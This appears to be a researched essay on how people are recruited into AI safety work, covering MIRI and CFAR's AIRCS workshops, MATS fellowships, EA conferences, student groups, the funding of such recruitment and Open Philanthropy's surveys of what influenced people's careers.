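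MIRI's application page, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, offered a free four-day workshop at a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. MIRI paid for participants' travel from anywhere in the world, and they met at its Berkeley office for the two-hour drive. It looked for participants in communities whose style of thinking seemed to suit the problem of AI risk, including functional programming, which builds software out of mathematical functions and attracts people who enjoy logic and proof.

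Edward Kmett, a well-known functional programmer who was working with MIRI, attended perhaps eight or ten of these workshops. He went partly to learn which ways of talking about AI safety worked with the programmers and mathematicians he knew, and which didn't. He had a reputation among them and did not want to give them a bad impression of MIRI. His presence gave programmers who admired his work but had never heard of MIRI a reason to take the subject seriously.

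Mornings and afternoons were typically spent on talks, classes, discussions and walks. One guest remembered that sessions lasted seventy minutes, with twenty-minute breaks, and that instructors repeated each session for groups of a half, a third or a quarter of the guests. Evenings were for games, a night hike or more conversation. Some classes taught CFAR's reasoning techniques, with more attention than usual to the errors people make when discussing AI risk. Others covered forecasting, competing views of where the technical problems lay, and possible lines of research.

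A staff member who commented on Salamon's 2025 announcement said that about a quarter of the programme was circling, a guided conversation in which people say what they are feeling at that moment and what they notice in one another. For example, one person might say that another seems defensive, and the other might answer that it feels more like righteous anger.

The staff had to explain circling to guests who had come to discuss AI. One staff member reasoned that a researcher's early hunches about which questions are worth pursuing are often hard to put into words, and that colleagues can share them more easily if they are good at sensing what another person finds exciting or doubtful. Many of the most promising people around CFAR seemed bad at this, so the staff borrowed circling from people who trained the skill. A critic asked why anyone should trust the feedback in a circle, and whether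 a skill learned there would carry over to other settings. The staff had no test results to offer. By about the end of 2019, CFAR was circling much less than it had two years earlier.

The staff also thought the subject could badly unsettle people. They compared the shock of taking these scenarios seriously to losing a childhood religion, and some joked about renaming CFAR the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". The singularity is a supposed point at which machines become so capable that the future is very hard to predict. If the arguments are right, helping people stay steady while they consider them is kind and useful. It also shows newcomers, before anyone has made the case, that the staff regard the danger as real and close.

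### One applicant's path in 2019

Arthur, a French computer scientist, had done postdoctoral research in logic and automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines. He knew MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing. In February 2019 he saw Yudkowsky share a post by Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI. Shlegeris encouraged software engineers in effective altruism to apply if they could imagine wanting to work there. Arthur didn't consider himself an effective altruist or quite a software engineer, but he applied for an internship and left the decision to MIRI.

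Arthur started with an online programming quiz, which he found very easy. A MIRI researcher then interviewed him in two one-hour calls. The first covered his background and reasons for applying, and the second was technical and included a short exercise. Arthur said early on that he had only skimmed MIRI's work and was not convinced the risk was serious. MIRI still invited him to AIRCS and set him a fourteen-hour programming task over two days. It paid him more for two hours of this work than a doctoral student in France earned in a day. Shlegeris later said the rate was below what a Bay Area contractor would charge, and that Arthur did the task well.

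At the workshop, Arthur kept asking why the staff thought the risk was so high. One person who had followed machine learning closely told him that the field was fewer than ten breakthroughs away from AI as capable as a human. Others pointed to the speed of progress, or said that if AI research stalled, someone would eventually simulate a human brain. Arthur agreed that progress was fast but did not think this showed where it would end. He expected the remaining steps to need expensive basic science, which companies would not fund and universities could no longer afford.

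He had one of these conversations straight after the class on double crux, a technique for finding what people would have to settle before they could agree. The technique worked, and he came away understanding that he was far more pessimistic than most of the staff about the future of research. He did not change his mind, and a MIRI staff member told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks.

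Shlegeris gave a talk on timelines, the estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most work. He compared the computing done by all the brains on Earth with what computers could do, then asked the guests what was wrong with the argument, which Arthur says he often did. Arthur gave a partial answer, that one would also have to simulate the brains' surroundings. His real objection was that the approach made no sense to him, because complicated things do not work until somebody has made them work. He kept this to himself, partly because it was hard to put into words and partly because he thought saying it would probably not help his application.

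The staff in Arthur's account asked for disagreement and seem to have meant it, but a guest who wanted a job from them had a reason to hold back his strongest point. If other guests also held back, the staff would have underestimated how much guests disagreed with them.

The circles bothered him more. As he understood it, the staff wanted him to be as honest as possible about his feelings while they were considering him for a job. In other classes the instructors asked guests to work on a personal problem, and his biggest problem was that he needed a job. The people helping him with it might later advise on whether to hire him. He also had to fill in a feedback form before he knew the result of his application. On a beach trip he told Shlegeris how awkward this was, and Shlegeris agreed but saw no way to change it. A few days after the workshop, MIRI turned Arthur down.

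Shlegeris and Salamon both replied when Arthur published his account. Shlegeris thought "as honest as possible" was a poor description of circling, but was sorry it had come across that way. He confirmed that the decision had depended on the workshop. Beforehand, his best guess had been that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit right away, but was clever enough that inviting him was worth the risk. He believed he had warned Arthur that combining the workshop with an interview would be awkward. Arthur did not remember the warning but accepted that he might have forgotten it.

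Salamon stressed that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, and that she hoped guests would go on to many kinds of work on AI safety. Arthur had understood her to teach that one should not explain AI risk to people who haven't asked to hear about it. She said this was her own habit, with exceptions, and not a rule for others. She thanked him for describing what had distressed him and said the staff were slowly improving the format. Another speaker at the workshop corrected Arthur's version of his talk, and Arthur conceded that he had got several things wrong. His account is therefore better evidence of how the workshop felt to an applicant than of what anyone said.

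Arthur suspected that his doubts about the risk had counted against him, whereas Shlegeris pointed to Arthur's lack of background. These explanations are hard to separate because the people who knew the field's arguments well in 2019 were mostly those who had found them interesting or worrying enough to keep reading. An employer who asked only for that background would have hired mostly believers, even without meaning to exclude sceptics.

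The staff member who estimated the share of circling also says that staff might spend days in deep personal conversation with a guest, trying to help, and then decide fairly quickly in a meeting that the guest hadn't made the cut. This could feel callous, and the staff discussed the tension at the time. The staff member thinks they handled it well overall and knows of no guest whom they exploited or treated badly. By this account, most guests had a good experience, and those who didn't mainly thought the workshop was a waste of time.

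### Salamon's reassessment

Salamon changed her mind in 2020 about how organisations like CFAR should work, and at the end of 2025 she described what she now thinks went wrong. She had been constantly frightened about AI risk. At the workshops she tried to put this fear aside and take an interest in the people there, but she was also there to make progress on AI risk.

This affected which guests she noticed and invited back. She looked for people who might do good work on AI safety, which to her meant people who were strong in mathematics or computer science and thought in "MIRI-ish ways". She also favoured people who might donate, organise other alumni or spread the rationalists' culture. She was too tired to care much about guests with skills or research habits that CFAR lacked and might have learned from. She believes that she and other leaders passed these preferences on to the alumni,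 whose community also became narrower.

This is close to what the lawyer had predicted in 2016. It also directly describes selection, in which a group's views come to differ from the population's because of who joins, stays or gets invited, without anyone changing their mind. Salamon's account carries weight because she helped make the choices she describes. But she published it in an appeal for donations to a reformed CFAR, which gave her some reason to emphasize the contrast with the past.

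She also regrets how much authority the instructors claimed, which she thinks was more than they had earned. She thinks both they and many guests expected CFAR to do something to people, and some guests arrived hoping that experts would tell them what to do. She now worries that practising this kind of deference, on a vague promise that it will help with AI, makes people easier for a cult leader to exploit. When outsiders criticised CFAR, she sometimes made sure they would have less information the next time.

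The staff were under pressure too, and many worked more than sixty hours a week. Salamon says she harmed some people by trying to work on parts of their minds that were not ready for outside pressure. These were mostly people who desperately wanted to matter to AI safety, not ordinary guests, and some felt that their lives would count for nothing if they lost their jobs at CFAR or MIRI.

### Former staff who object, and the new workshops

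CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022 and then stopped again. In June 2025 one of its instructors planned to teach a few classes at a summer camp, and CFAR reports that the plan grew into a small workshop with several instructors. That autumn Salamon announced two full workshops.

Duncan Sabien, who had been CFAR's curriculum director and wrote its handbook, responded that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He says he saw certain staff members sometimes put other aims, which they often did not disclose, ahead of guests' interests. He estimates that this caused no problem for at least 95% of guests. He worries about the few whom a staff member thought they could use, and he doesn't trust some of the same people to do better now. He declined to give details, which makes the charge hard to assess.

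Salamon rejects it. She says that she and her colleagues felt a duty of care throughout, and that when she hoped to recruit a guest for AI safety she generally told them so. She admits to other errors, about how groups think and how she set up the community. The two may be describing different people or incidents, and their public exchange is too general to settle the matter.

Tsvi, a commenter whom the old workshops had helped, thinks CFAR often damaged people's thinking through the ordinary effects of being in a group, and that newcomers had too little say in the story the group told about itself. Salamon largely accepts this criticism, agrees that the problem is hard to fix, and gives it as the main reason the restart took her five years. Several old friends and colleagues had quieter doubts, but most of the people she heard from were pleased, including the former instructors Renshin and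 Adam Scholl.

Readers also asked about psychosis. Salamon knew of two guests, out of about 1,800, who had a full manic or psychotic episode during or soon after a workshop, and one of them had taken cannabis there. A third person had an episode after CFAR accepted them but before they attended. These numbers are too small to show whether the workshops raise the risk. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or ask their psychiatrist first.

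The first of the new workshops was held in California in November 2025. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* reports that it went quite well. About two-thirds of the teaching came from the old programme, including the inner simulator and double crux. The new material covered topics such as pride in one's work and where people find the energy for hard projects. Participants gave the highest ratings to an exercise in which one person worked on whatever they liked for about ten minutes while a partner followed their directions, and then the two swapped roles. Salamon felt relaxed around the participants, and a fellow instructor, Jack Carroll, said that he no longer felt he had anything to sell. These are the organisers' impressions and the results of a survey taken at the workshop, so they are better evidence of the mood than of any lasting effect.

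The workshop lost about $28,400. Guests under 25 and those on lower incomes now pay around $2,000, and the highest earners pay about $5,000. At the end of 2025 CFAR had enough money for roughly four months, and Salamon was seeking $200,000 in donations to get comfortably through 2026. She planned four workshops for that year and expected them to lose money overall. The first took place near Austin, Texas, in January. In June CFAR announced the next, in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October.

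Salamon says the new CFAR does not exist to recruit people to AI safety or to persuade anyone about AI policy. She no longer asks donors or guests to pay for the sake of a distant benefit to the world. That appeal brought in most of CFAR's donations before 2020, and she isn't sure enough people will pay without it. If they don't, she plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old approach.

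## Conferences, student groups, retreats and fellowships

AIRCS had room for about 270 guests in two years. Other channels have since outgrown it and reach thousands of people a year, with separate organisations running each part. A recruit typically joins a student group or reading course, goes to a large conference, gets an invitation to a retreat, wins a place at a bootcamp or fellowship, and then finds a job, though many people skip a step or two. Funders call this capacity building, meaning work that brings people into a field.

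Much of the first-hand evidence about these steps comes from Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, asked people whose work she rates highly how they had come to do it. She acknowledges that she chose them herself, and the AI model Claude drafted most of the summaries of their stories. The testimonials are good evidence of how recruitment works when it succeeds, but they don't show how often it fails.

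### Student groups and reading courses

When Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, someone gave him a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Harvard had no formal AI safety group yet, but seven to ten people met every week in a dining hall to talk about the subject, and Wu joined them. Other students kept reminding him to apply for programmes. He told Bergal that they seemed to believe in him and to want to make sure he didn't get lost. He later became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student group formed after he arrived, and now works on alignment at OpenAI.

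Almost anyone can come to a dining-hall discussion or sign up for a reading course. At this stage, the students who run the group select people informally by deciding whom to encourage. Newcomers leave with friends who take the subject seriously and know what to apply for next. At Oxford, Catherine Brewer became interested in AI safety by arguing about it with friends from the effective-altruist group. Someone in the group then told Brewer to apply for a summer fellowship.

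Careers advice sometimes brings people into alignment research too. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, was expecting to go into finance when he had a call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge. The adviser persuaded him to stop trying to settle his whole career at once and put him in touch with people in the field. He already knew some of them but had never got round to contacting them.

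The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports that about 935 people completed introductory courses in 2025 at the student groups in its two support programmes, up from about 760 the year before, and another 769 finished the Centre's online courses. These courses cover effective altruism in general. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

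### EA Global

EA Global is the effective altruists' main conference series. Each event lasts two or three days and has talks and workshops, but the one-to-one meetings matter most for recruitment. A student can ask a researcher for half an hour and find out what the job is like, who is hiring and whether applying is realistic. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports 1,596 people at the June 2025 event and probably more than 10,000 meetings. If each meeting was between two people, the average guest had about a dozen that weekend. After subtracting income, the organisers spent about $850 per guest.

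The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the conference and reviews the applications. It looks for people who have begun to act on effective-altruist ideas, and steers beginners towards smaller regional events called EAGx. *David Solar's quick takes* says the bar is lower than many people assume and encourages anyone seriously exploring an important problem to apply. The Centre also asks the student groups it mentors to send their committed members, and some groups hold events where members fill in their applications together. Students in an active group therefore get help with applying that unaffiliated students do not.

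In 2025, 2,943 people went to at least one EA Global, 28% more than in 2024. The organisers expected over 1,000 people at the San Francisco event in February 2026. By early May, that month's London event had received more applications than the previous year's, and Solar expected it to be the largest yet. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group, reported meeting the funder Longview Philanthropy, the forecasting group Epoch and the UK government's AI safety institute there.

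The conferences cover more than AI, but someone who went to the 2025 London event for another subject, such as its panel on insect farming, could easily have left thinking about AI. More than 400 people filled the closing session to hear MacAskill and a colleague discuss how effective altruism relates to AI safety.

Conference attendees mainly gain contacts. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) counts over 18,000 attendees since 2018, who reported 155,000 "meaningful connections", an average of between eight and nine each. The number of careers these connections changed is less clear. When a reader asked about this in early 2026, an employee of the Centre replied that he had joined the month before to start measuring such effects.

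### Retreats by invitation

Retreats are much smaller than conferences and last longer, and the organisers usually choose whom to invite. Two held in the Bay Area in 2022 come up repeatedly in Bergal's testimonials. Icecone was a Berkeley workshop on AI risk where Ryan Kidd, who now directs the MATS fellowship, met many of his future colleagues. Impact Generator was a series of small workshops on global catastrophic risks.

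Aric Floyd went to Icecone after people from Stanford's effective-altruist group had asked him to help start a similar group at MIT. He thought the amount the organisers spent on each guest was "kind of absurd", and he took it as a sign that they thought it worthwhile for him personally to work on the problem. He left feeling that he should do something about AI risk with his life, but less convinced that theoretical alignment research was the way to proceed. He now presents videos about AI risk. A flattered student may mistake lavish hospitality, which is evidence of how seriously the hosts take AI risk, for evidence that they are right.

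For Max Nadeau, the important part of the Impact Generator retreat was a conversation with Tao Lin of Redwood Research, who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a bootcamp and three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he hadn't known that anyone worked on making it go well. Students at Harvard put him in touch with the field, and one contact led to an invitation to the retreat. He had planned to spend three days in the Bay Area but stayed for six weeks, and he calls the experience "extremely random".

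Student groups still hold retreats. *Are we cooked?* (2026) is a Carnegie Mellon student's account of one that the Harvard and MIT groups ran in late March 2026, with all expenses covered. On the first evening, an Anthropic employee asked the audience to write down the probability that AI would kill a billion people or more under various scenarios, such as different kinds of regulation. Staff from Redwood and METR gave talks, and attendees met in small discussion groups and one-to-one. On the second day, the student talked and thought about AI safety from ten in the morning until five the next morning.

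The account is unusually useful because it records some of the student's views from before the weekend. On the flight there, the student wrote that the world would not end in five years, so students should not drop out, and that AI companies deserved distrust. By the first night, the student wondered whether working at OpenAI was "inherently wrong". On the flight home, the student saw real reasons to think that AI might soon automate all research, but still planned to go to graduate school and wanted strong regulation. This is one person's blog, written when tired, and the student admits to having been only half serious about some of the earlier views.

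### Bootcamps and fellowships

Redwood Research ran two bootcamps that often led to work in Berkeley. MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, taught practical machine learning, and REMIX taught mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. Redwood could watch participants work for weeks before deciding whether to offer them anything more.

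The bootcamp where Nadeau taught led to an internship at Redwood, for which he took a semester off college. During the internship he got to know Ajeya Cotra, who had offered him a job at Open Philanthropy by the time he graduated. Wu met the people at Constellation through his REMIX course and then applied for a Redwood internship. He counts the chance to visit Constellation among the main influences on his career. Constellation's Astra Fellowship makes such contact routine because it takes place in the same space.

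MATS is the largest of these fellowships with published admissions data. Full-time students at Stanford started it, and its first full programme had 31 fellows and seven mentors, with five weeks online and eight in Berkeley (MATS, *Summer 2022*). MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The programme now runs three times a year. The winter programme offers twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, with $6,400 a month, a computing budget, and free housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026). Most fellows have chosen Berkeley. MATS urges fellows to come in person because it considers daily contact with other fellows a core part of the experience (MATS, *Summer 2025*).

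Demand has grown even faster than the programme. In 2025, Transformer reported that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years. For the summer of 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
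| Invited to an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model removed the clearly unsuitable applicants and scored the rest against written criteria. Mentors then reviewed the remaining applicants and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows, who often pick their own research projects. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors competed for places, asking for a total of 223 fellows when MATS expected to accept 80.

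One question on the MATS application bears directly on shared assumptions. MATS asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order and scored how closely each answer matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the best-matching fifth and 3.8% of those in the worst-matching fifth. Most of this gap arose before the mentors saw any applications. The analysis recommends keeping the question as a low-effort screen.

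This is the clearest measurement of selection at any of these steps, but it has more than one explanation. Applicants who know the field well may both give the expected order and do better research. The same analysis found that applicants who had taken part in more kinds of AI safety activity were barely more likely to impress a mentor. Knowing people in the field seems to help more than having taken courses. A broader review, MATS (2026), found that references from people at AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other types of reference.

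MATS accepts some outsiders. One applicant with no machine-learning experience on their résumé won a place in a group run by OpenAI's safety team (*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, 2026).

MATS reports on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It also says that about a tenth have helped to found organisations or research teams, including Apollo Research, whose founder Marius Hobbhahn developed his plan for it during the fellowship. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about what they had gained, 32 cited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, but skills were still the most common answer, which suggests that the fellowship does more than help people meet.

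### From a Harvard reading group to a job at Redwood

According to Bergal's testimonials, Adam Kaufman went through nearly every step. He had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it, but he assumed that nobody would in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team. He found the people there extremely cool and made most of his close friends among them.

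Kaufman says that being around clever people who planned careers in AI safety was probably necessary for him to consider one seriously. He was also influenced by watching language models improve during those years, which made him more convinced that the problem was urgent.

The second meeting was at a joint retreat of the Harvard and MIT groups. Kaufman talked in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, who had once recruited for MIRI and now runs Redwood. Kaufman thinks he would probably not have his current job without that conversation. He applied to MATS and spent the fellowship at Redwood.

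Kaufman enjoyed the fellowship so much that he took time off from his degree, and Redwood had months to see what he could do. He says the internship was necessary for him to take a full-time job there. Shlegeris had met him socially and supervised his trial before having to decide about a permanent job, whereas an ordinary employer would have first met him at an interview.

As far as the testimonial shows, Kaufman did not attend EA Global along the way. He already believed that superintelligence would be dangerous before any of these meetings. At Harvard, his views changed on how soon it might come and whether he could do anything about it.

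### The money

Coefficient Giving pays for much of this. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, a third of the foundation's AI grantmakers. Some of the money goes to work on other catastrophic risks, but the total comes to more than $130,000 for every full-time equivalent in McAleese's estimate of the whole AI safety field.

The team's largest grantees include MATS, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Constellation and 80,000 Hours, and it also funds many university groups. A recruit can therefore join a student group, fly to a conference, take a fellowship and work in a shared office, all with the same foundation's support. The foundation also hires from the channels it funds. Of the nine people in Bergal's testimonials, Nadeau and Brewer now work at Coefficient Giving. Julian Hazell also works there. He endorses Bergal's argument and credits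 one of the foundation's career grants with speeding up his start in AI governance.

### The multiplier argument

Bergal thinks recruitment deserves more people as well as more money. She starts from the idea that someone who does useful research, and spends a little of their time persuading an equally talented friend to do the same work for life, contributes almost two careers instead of one.

She names two premises. The recruit must contribute at least as much as the recruiter would have in the time spent recruiting, and it must be possible to persuade people of similar ability. Most of her evidence supports the second. Besides the testimonials, she cites her team's 2023 survey, in which 60% of respondents named a project the team funded among their four main influences. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* relies on the same survey to argue that the field would have grown much less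 without deliberate recruitment, so the two sources do not independently confirm each other.

The argument also assumes that the recruit would not have joined anyway. Suppose someone spends a year recruiting one person. If that person would otherwise have spent forty years in finance, the year of recruiting adds forty years of work. If they would have joined six months later anyway, it adds only six months, half a year less than the recruiter spent.

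The testimonials include people who might otherwise have chosen another career and people who would probably have entered the field anyway. Nanda nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street before he chose a year of AI safety internships. Brewer guesses that friends at Oxford brought forward an interest in AI safety by perhaps six months, though that then led to a fellowship. Hazell thinks he would probably have reached the field eventually. Recruiting many students can be worthwhile even if many cases resemble the last two, but this is a better argument for running a large programme than for persuading one friend.

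From this, Bergal concludes that many of the people who only narrowly get hired by organisations such as Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting or joining a recruitment organisation. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two options. Shlegeris told her he didn't know how many of them could do such work, but that those who could should strongly consider it. He added that MATS had helped produce a huge amount of research he was glad to have, and that anyone who advised against working there in its early days was badly wrong.

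### Objections

Several readers of the post worried about where recruits end up. The strongest complaint is that fellowships now serve largely as internships for AI companies, at donors' expense. The arrangement does resemble an internship. MATS mentors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some fellows continue with their mentors for another six months or more. A company can watch a fellow work for weeks while a charity pays the stipend. But the 75% figure combines alumni in companies' safety teams with those at non-profits, so it can't show whether "largely" is fair.

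A narrower worry is that some recruits go on to capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. An earlier survey by MATS found a few alumni doing this, including one on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the main stage of training a model. In the comments under Bergal's post, one reader used that survey to estimate three alumni in capabilities work for every hundred in safety. Someone from MATS later gave a higher ratio of one in capabilities for every eight in safety.

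The same reader argued that an even split between capabilities and safety would still help. If the world had 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each would improve the ratio from ten to one to seven to one. This argument depends on the ratio being what matters. Someone who thinks the danger comes from how fast AI improves would count the 500 extra capabilities researchers as a loss. Another commenter pointed out that safety research can also speed up AI progress, if it makes today's models easier to use without solving the safety problem for much more capable ones.

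The longest exchange was about past recruitment. One commenter said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic loosely count as results of earlier recruitment by people worried about existential risk, and that if so, capacity building had probably done more harm than good. Habryka, who had closed the Lightcone offices partly over this worry, found the conclusion plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who blames the recruiters for the companies should also credit them with building a community that had studied the danger for years before most people noticed it. Bergal agreed and added that without that community the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She expects recruitment to speed up AI much less from now on, because so many other people and so much other money have entered the industry.

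Habryka added that some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. He thinks the bad kind mostly sends people to places where their incentives will be to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves, while the good kind puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, a MATS fellow who moves to a forecasting group could count as a good outcome and one who moves to an AI company as a bad one, although both appear in the programme's figures as successes.

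Other readers objected on behalf of the recruits. One had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should leave that work. Another commenter answered that the field also needs managers, policy researchers and communicators. The commenter said that Kairos, which supports university groups, had tried to word its decision emails so that poorly suited applicants would consider other work and promising ones would not give up after one rejection.

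One commenter who expected very advanced AI by 2028 doubted that newcomers had time to become useful. The commenter guessed that perhaps half of those who started in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal replied that many recruits, even some university students, had done useful work within a year of getting involved. She conceded that the objection had some merit for programmes aimed at high-school students.

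## Who came through these channels, and into which schools of research

The best numbers on how people reached the field come from two surveys that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran in 2020 and 2023 to find out whether its spending on recruitment worked. Both surveys included people outside alignment research, and the published results don't link influences to schools of research. The results give a rough idea of which channels mattered, but the schools people joined can only be traced through individual careers.

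### The 2020 survey

Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes an invitation-only survey of people doing, or interested in, work for the long-term future. Advisers suggested people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and they had first noticed the promise of most of these people since mid-2017. The foundation invited 242 people, and 217 answered between September and November 2020. The questionnaire took about three hours, and each respondent could keep a $200 fee or give it to charity.

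In Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021), about 61% of respondents had studied at one of fifteen leading universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. Some did technical work on AI. Others were heading for government policy, philosophy or jobs in effective-altruist organisations, and many were too young for Rose to tell what they would end up doing.

To measure influence, Rose first asked respondents to name the four things, of any kind, that had most increased the good they expected to do since they were eleven. Later they rated a list of 34 organisations, authors and meeting places. An item gained ten points from each person it had "helped a lot", three from each it had helped and one from each it had slightly helped, and it lost points on the same scale for hindering people. Rose calculated the results twice, once weighting all respondents equally and once weighting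 each in proportion to the advisers' guess at the value of that person's career.

Seven influences did well on most of these measures:

- 80,000 Hours;
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, mostly because of its conferences;
- local and university effective-altruist groups;
- the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford;
- the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

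CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI formed a second tier, scoring high on some measures and much lower on others. OpenAI did well mainly when Rose weighted people by career value, because its employees tended to get high weights and to credit their employer. CFAR's score covers its ordinary workshops and AIRCS, which it ran with MIRI. When someone named AIRCS as a top influence, Rose split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI, so the published results don't show how many people AIRCS brought in.

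The best of the 34 items earned about forty times as many points as the worst, and none earned more than a tenth of the total. Rose had thought the gaps might be larger, with a few recruitment efforts mattering a hundred times more than the rest.

Conversations mattered a great deal. Rose divided up the credit from the open question, leaving out answers that fitted no category. About 40% went to organisations, 30% to particular people whom respondents had dealt with directly, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to groups and forums. Through their advice and introductions, a few individuals had as much influence as whole organisations. This fits the stories from shared offices and retreats, though it rests on only one of Rose's measures.

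Just over half of the answers to the open question had no clear connection with effective altruism or the rationalists. Some people named their mothers, or said they had always been altruistic. Respondents traced much of what they valued in their careers to something else, even though the movement's main funder had picked them.

Ten of the 34 items were rationalist or close to it, and respondents disliked these or felt harmed by them more often than the others. Some of these items still had a large positive effect overall. The survey probably understates the dislike, because anyone a workshop or forum had driven away entirely would not have been on the guest list.

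### The 2023 survey and the apparent turn to student groups

In 2023 the foundation surveyed 329 people, again including some who were only likely to enter the field. They too had to name their top four influences without a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the results, including these:

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
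| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective-altruist conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research, including its bootcamps | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

CFAR does not appear in the published table, even though the table includes items that only five people named. In 2020 it ranked fourth on the equivalent open question, with every respondent weighted equally. This looks like a shift from rationalist workshops to student groups, and at least the decline in workshops is probably real, because CFAR stopped its regular workshops in early 2020 and the 2023 answers mostly describe what happened to people between 2020 and 2022.

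The rise of student groups is harder to establish. When Rose weighted the 2020 respondents by career value, effective-altruist groups already ranked first on the open questions, or level with 80,000 Hours. University groups accounted for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the influence of all groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone for around half. Student groups were therefore a leading channel in both surveys. Yudkowsky's writing also kept its position, with one fewer mention than the conferences in 2023, so the rationalists were still reaching people through text after losing their main workshop.

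The 2020 and 2023 percentages can't be compared directly, because in 2020 Rose mostly reported each item's share of all the answers or points, whereas the 2023 table gives the share of people who named an item. The foundation also chose its respondents differently. In 2020 it looked for people who had gained notice over the previous few years, and most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018. In 2023 it found people in a more ad hoc way, some of them through organisations that do recruitment, so the sample will naturally contain many people who feel they owe something to recruiters.

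The 2% figure for MATS is the one most likely to mislead readers today, because the programme was still new and small in 2022 and few people could have named it. The field as a whole also almost tripled between 2022 and 2025, by McAleese's estimates, so nearly two-thirds of the people now in it, or more if many have left, probably arrived after the period that the 2023 survey covers.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

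Both surveys leave out almost everyone who tried a channel and went elsewhere, so they don't show what share of the people who tried each channel stayed in the field. If 82 people say that a university group set them on their path, they could be 82 of 200 students who joined such groups, or 82 of 20,000.

The foundation was also asking people about work it had funded. It knew who had given which answer in 2020, and some respondents could expect to apply to it for money later. The effect shows in Open Philanthropy's own ranking, which was first or second when respondents saw its name on a list and thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name influences unprompted. Rose advised readers to more or less ignore the higher rankings. Asya Bergal, who published the 2023 results, likewise warns that respondents may have had the foundation's grantees in mind because they knew who was asking.

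People are not very reliable about their own histories either. Rose looked closely at fifty sets of answers from 2020 and found that about a fifth of respondents had left an organisation, author or meeting place out of their top four influences, then ranked it above one of those four later in the same questionnaire. The questionnaire took three hours, which may explain some of the inconsistency. But the inconsistency also suggests that people asked why they work on AI safety put together a reasonable story on the spot, based partly on how they were asked.

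Some respondents to the 2023 survey had not yet entered the field, and the foundation did not randomly sample those who had, so 80,000 Hours is a little too generous in describing them as "in the field".

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* was open to any effective altruist and drew about ten times as many people as Rose's survey. Among those who became involved in 2020, 17.1% had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 16.5% from 80,000 Hours and 15.2% from podcasts. The importance of 80,000 Hours and of friends therefore isn't an artefact of whom the foundation invited. But this survey covered how people joined effective altruism, and most effective altruists do not go on to do alignment research.

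### MIRI and Paul Christiano's line of work

MIRI's researchers have mostly worked on theory, asking in mathematical terms what an agent is and how one could have safe goals. Nate Soares worked at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards, and he became its executive director in June 2015. In *Taking the reins at MIRI*, Soares thanks the LessWrong community for its "key role" in the institute's history. His essay *On saving the world* presents his life as a "rationalist coming-of-age story" that starts with a Catholic childhood.

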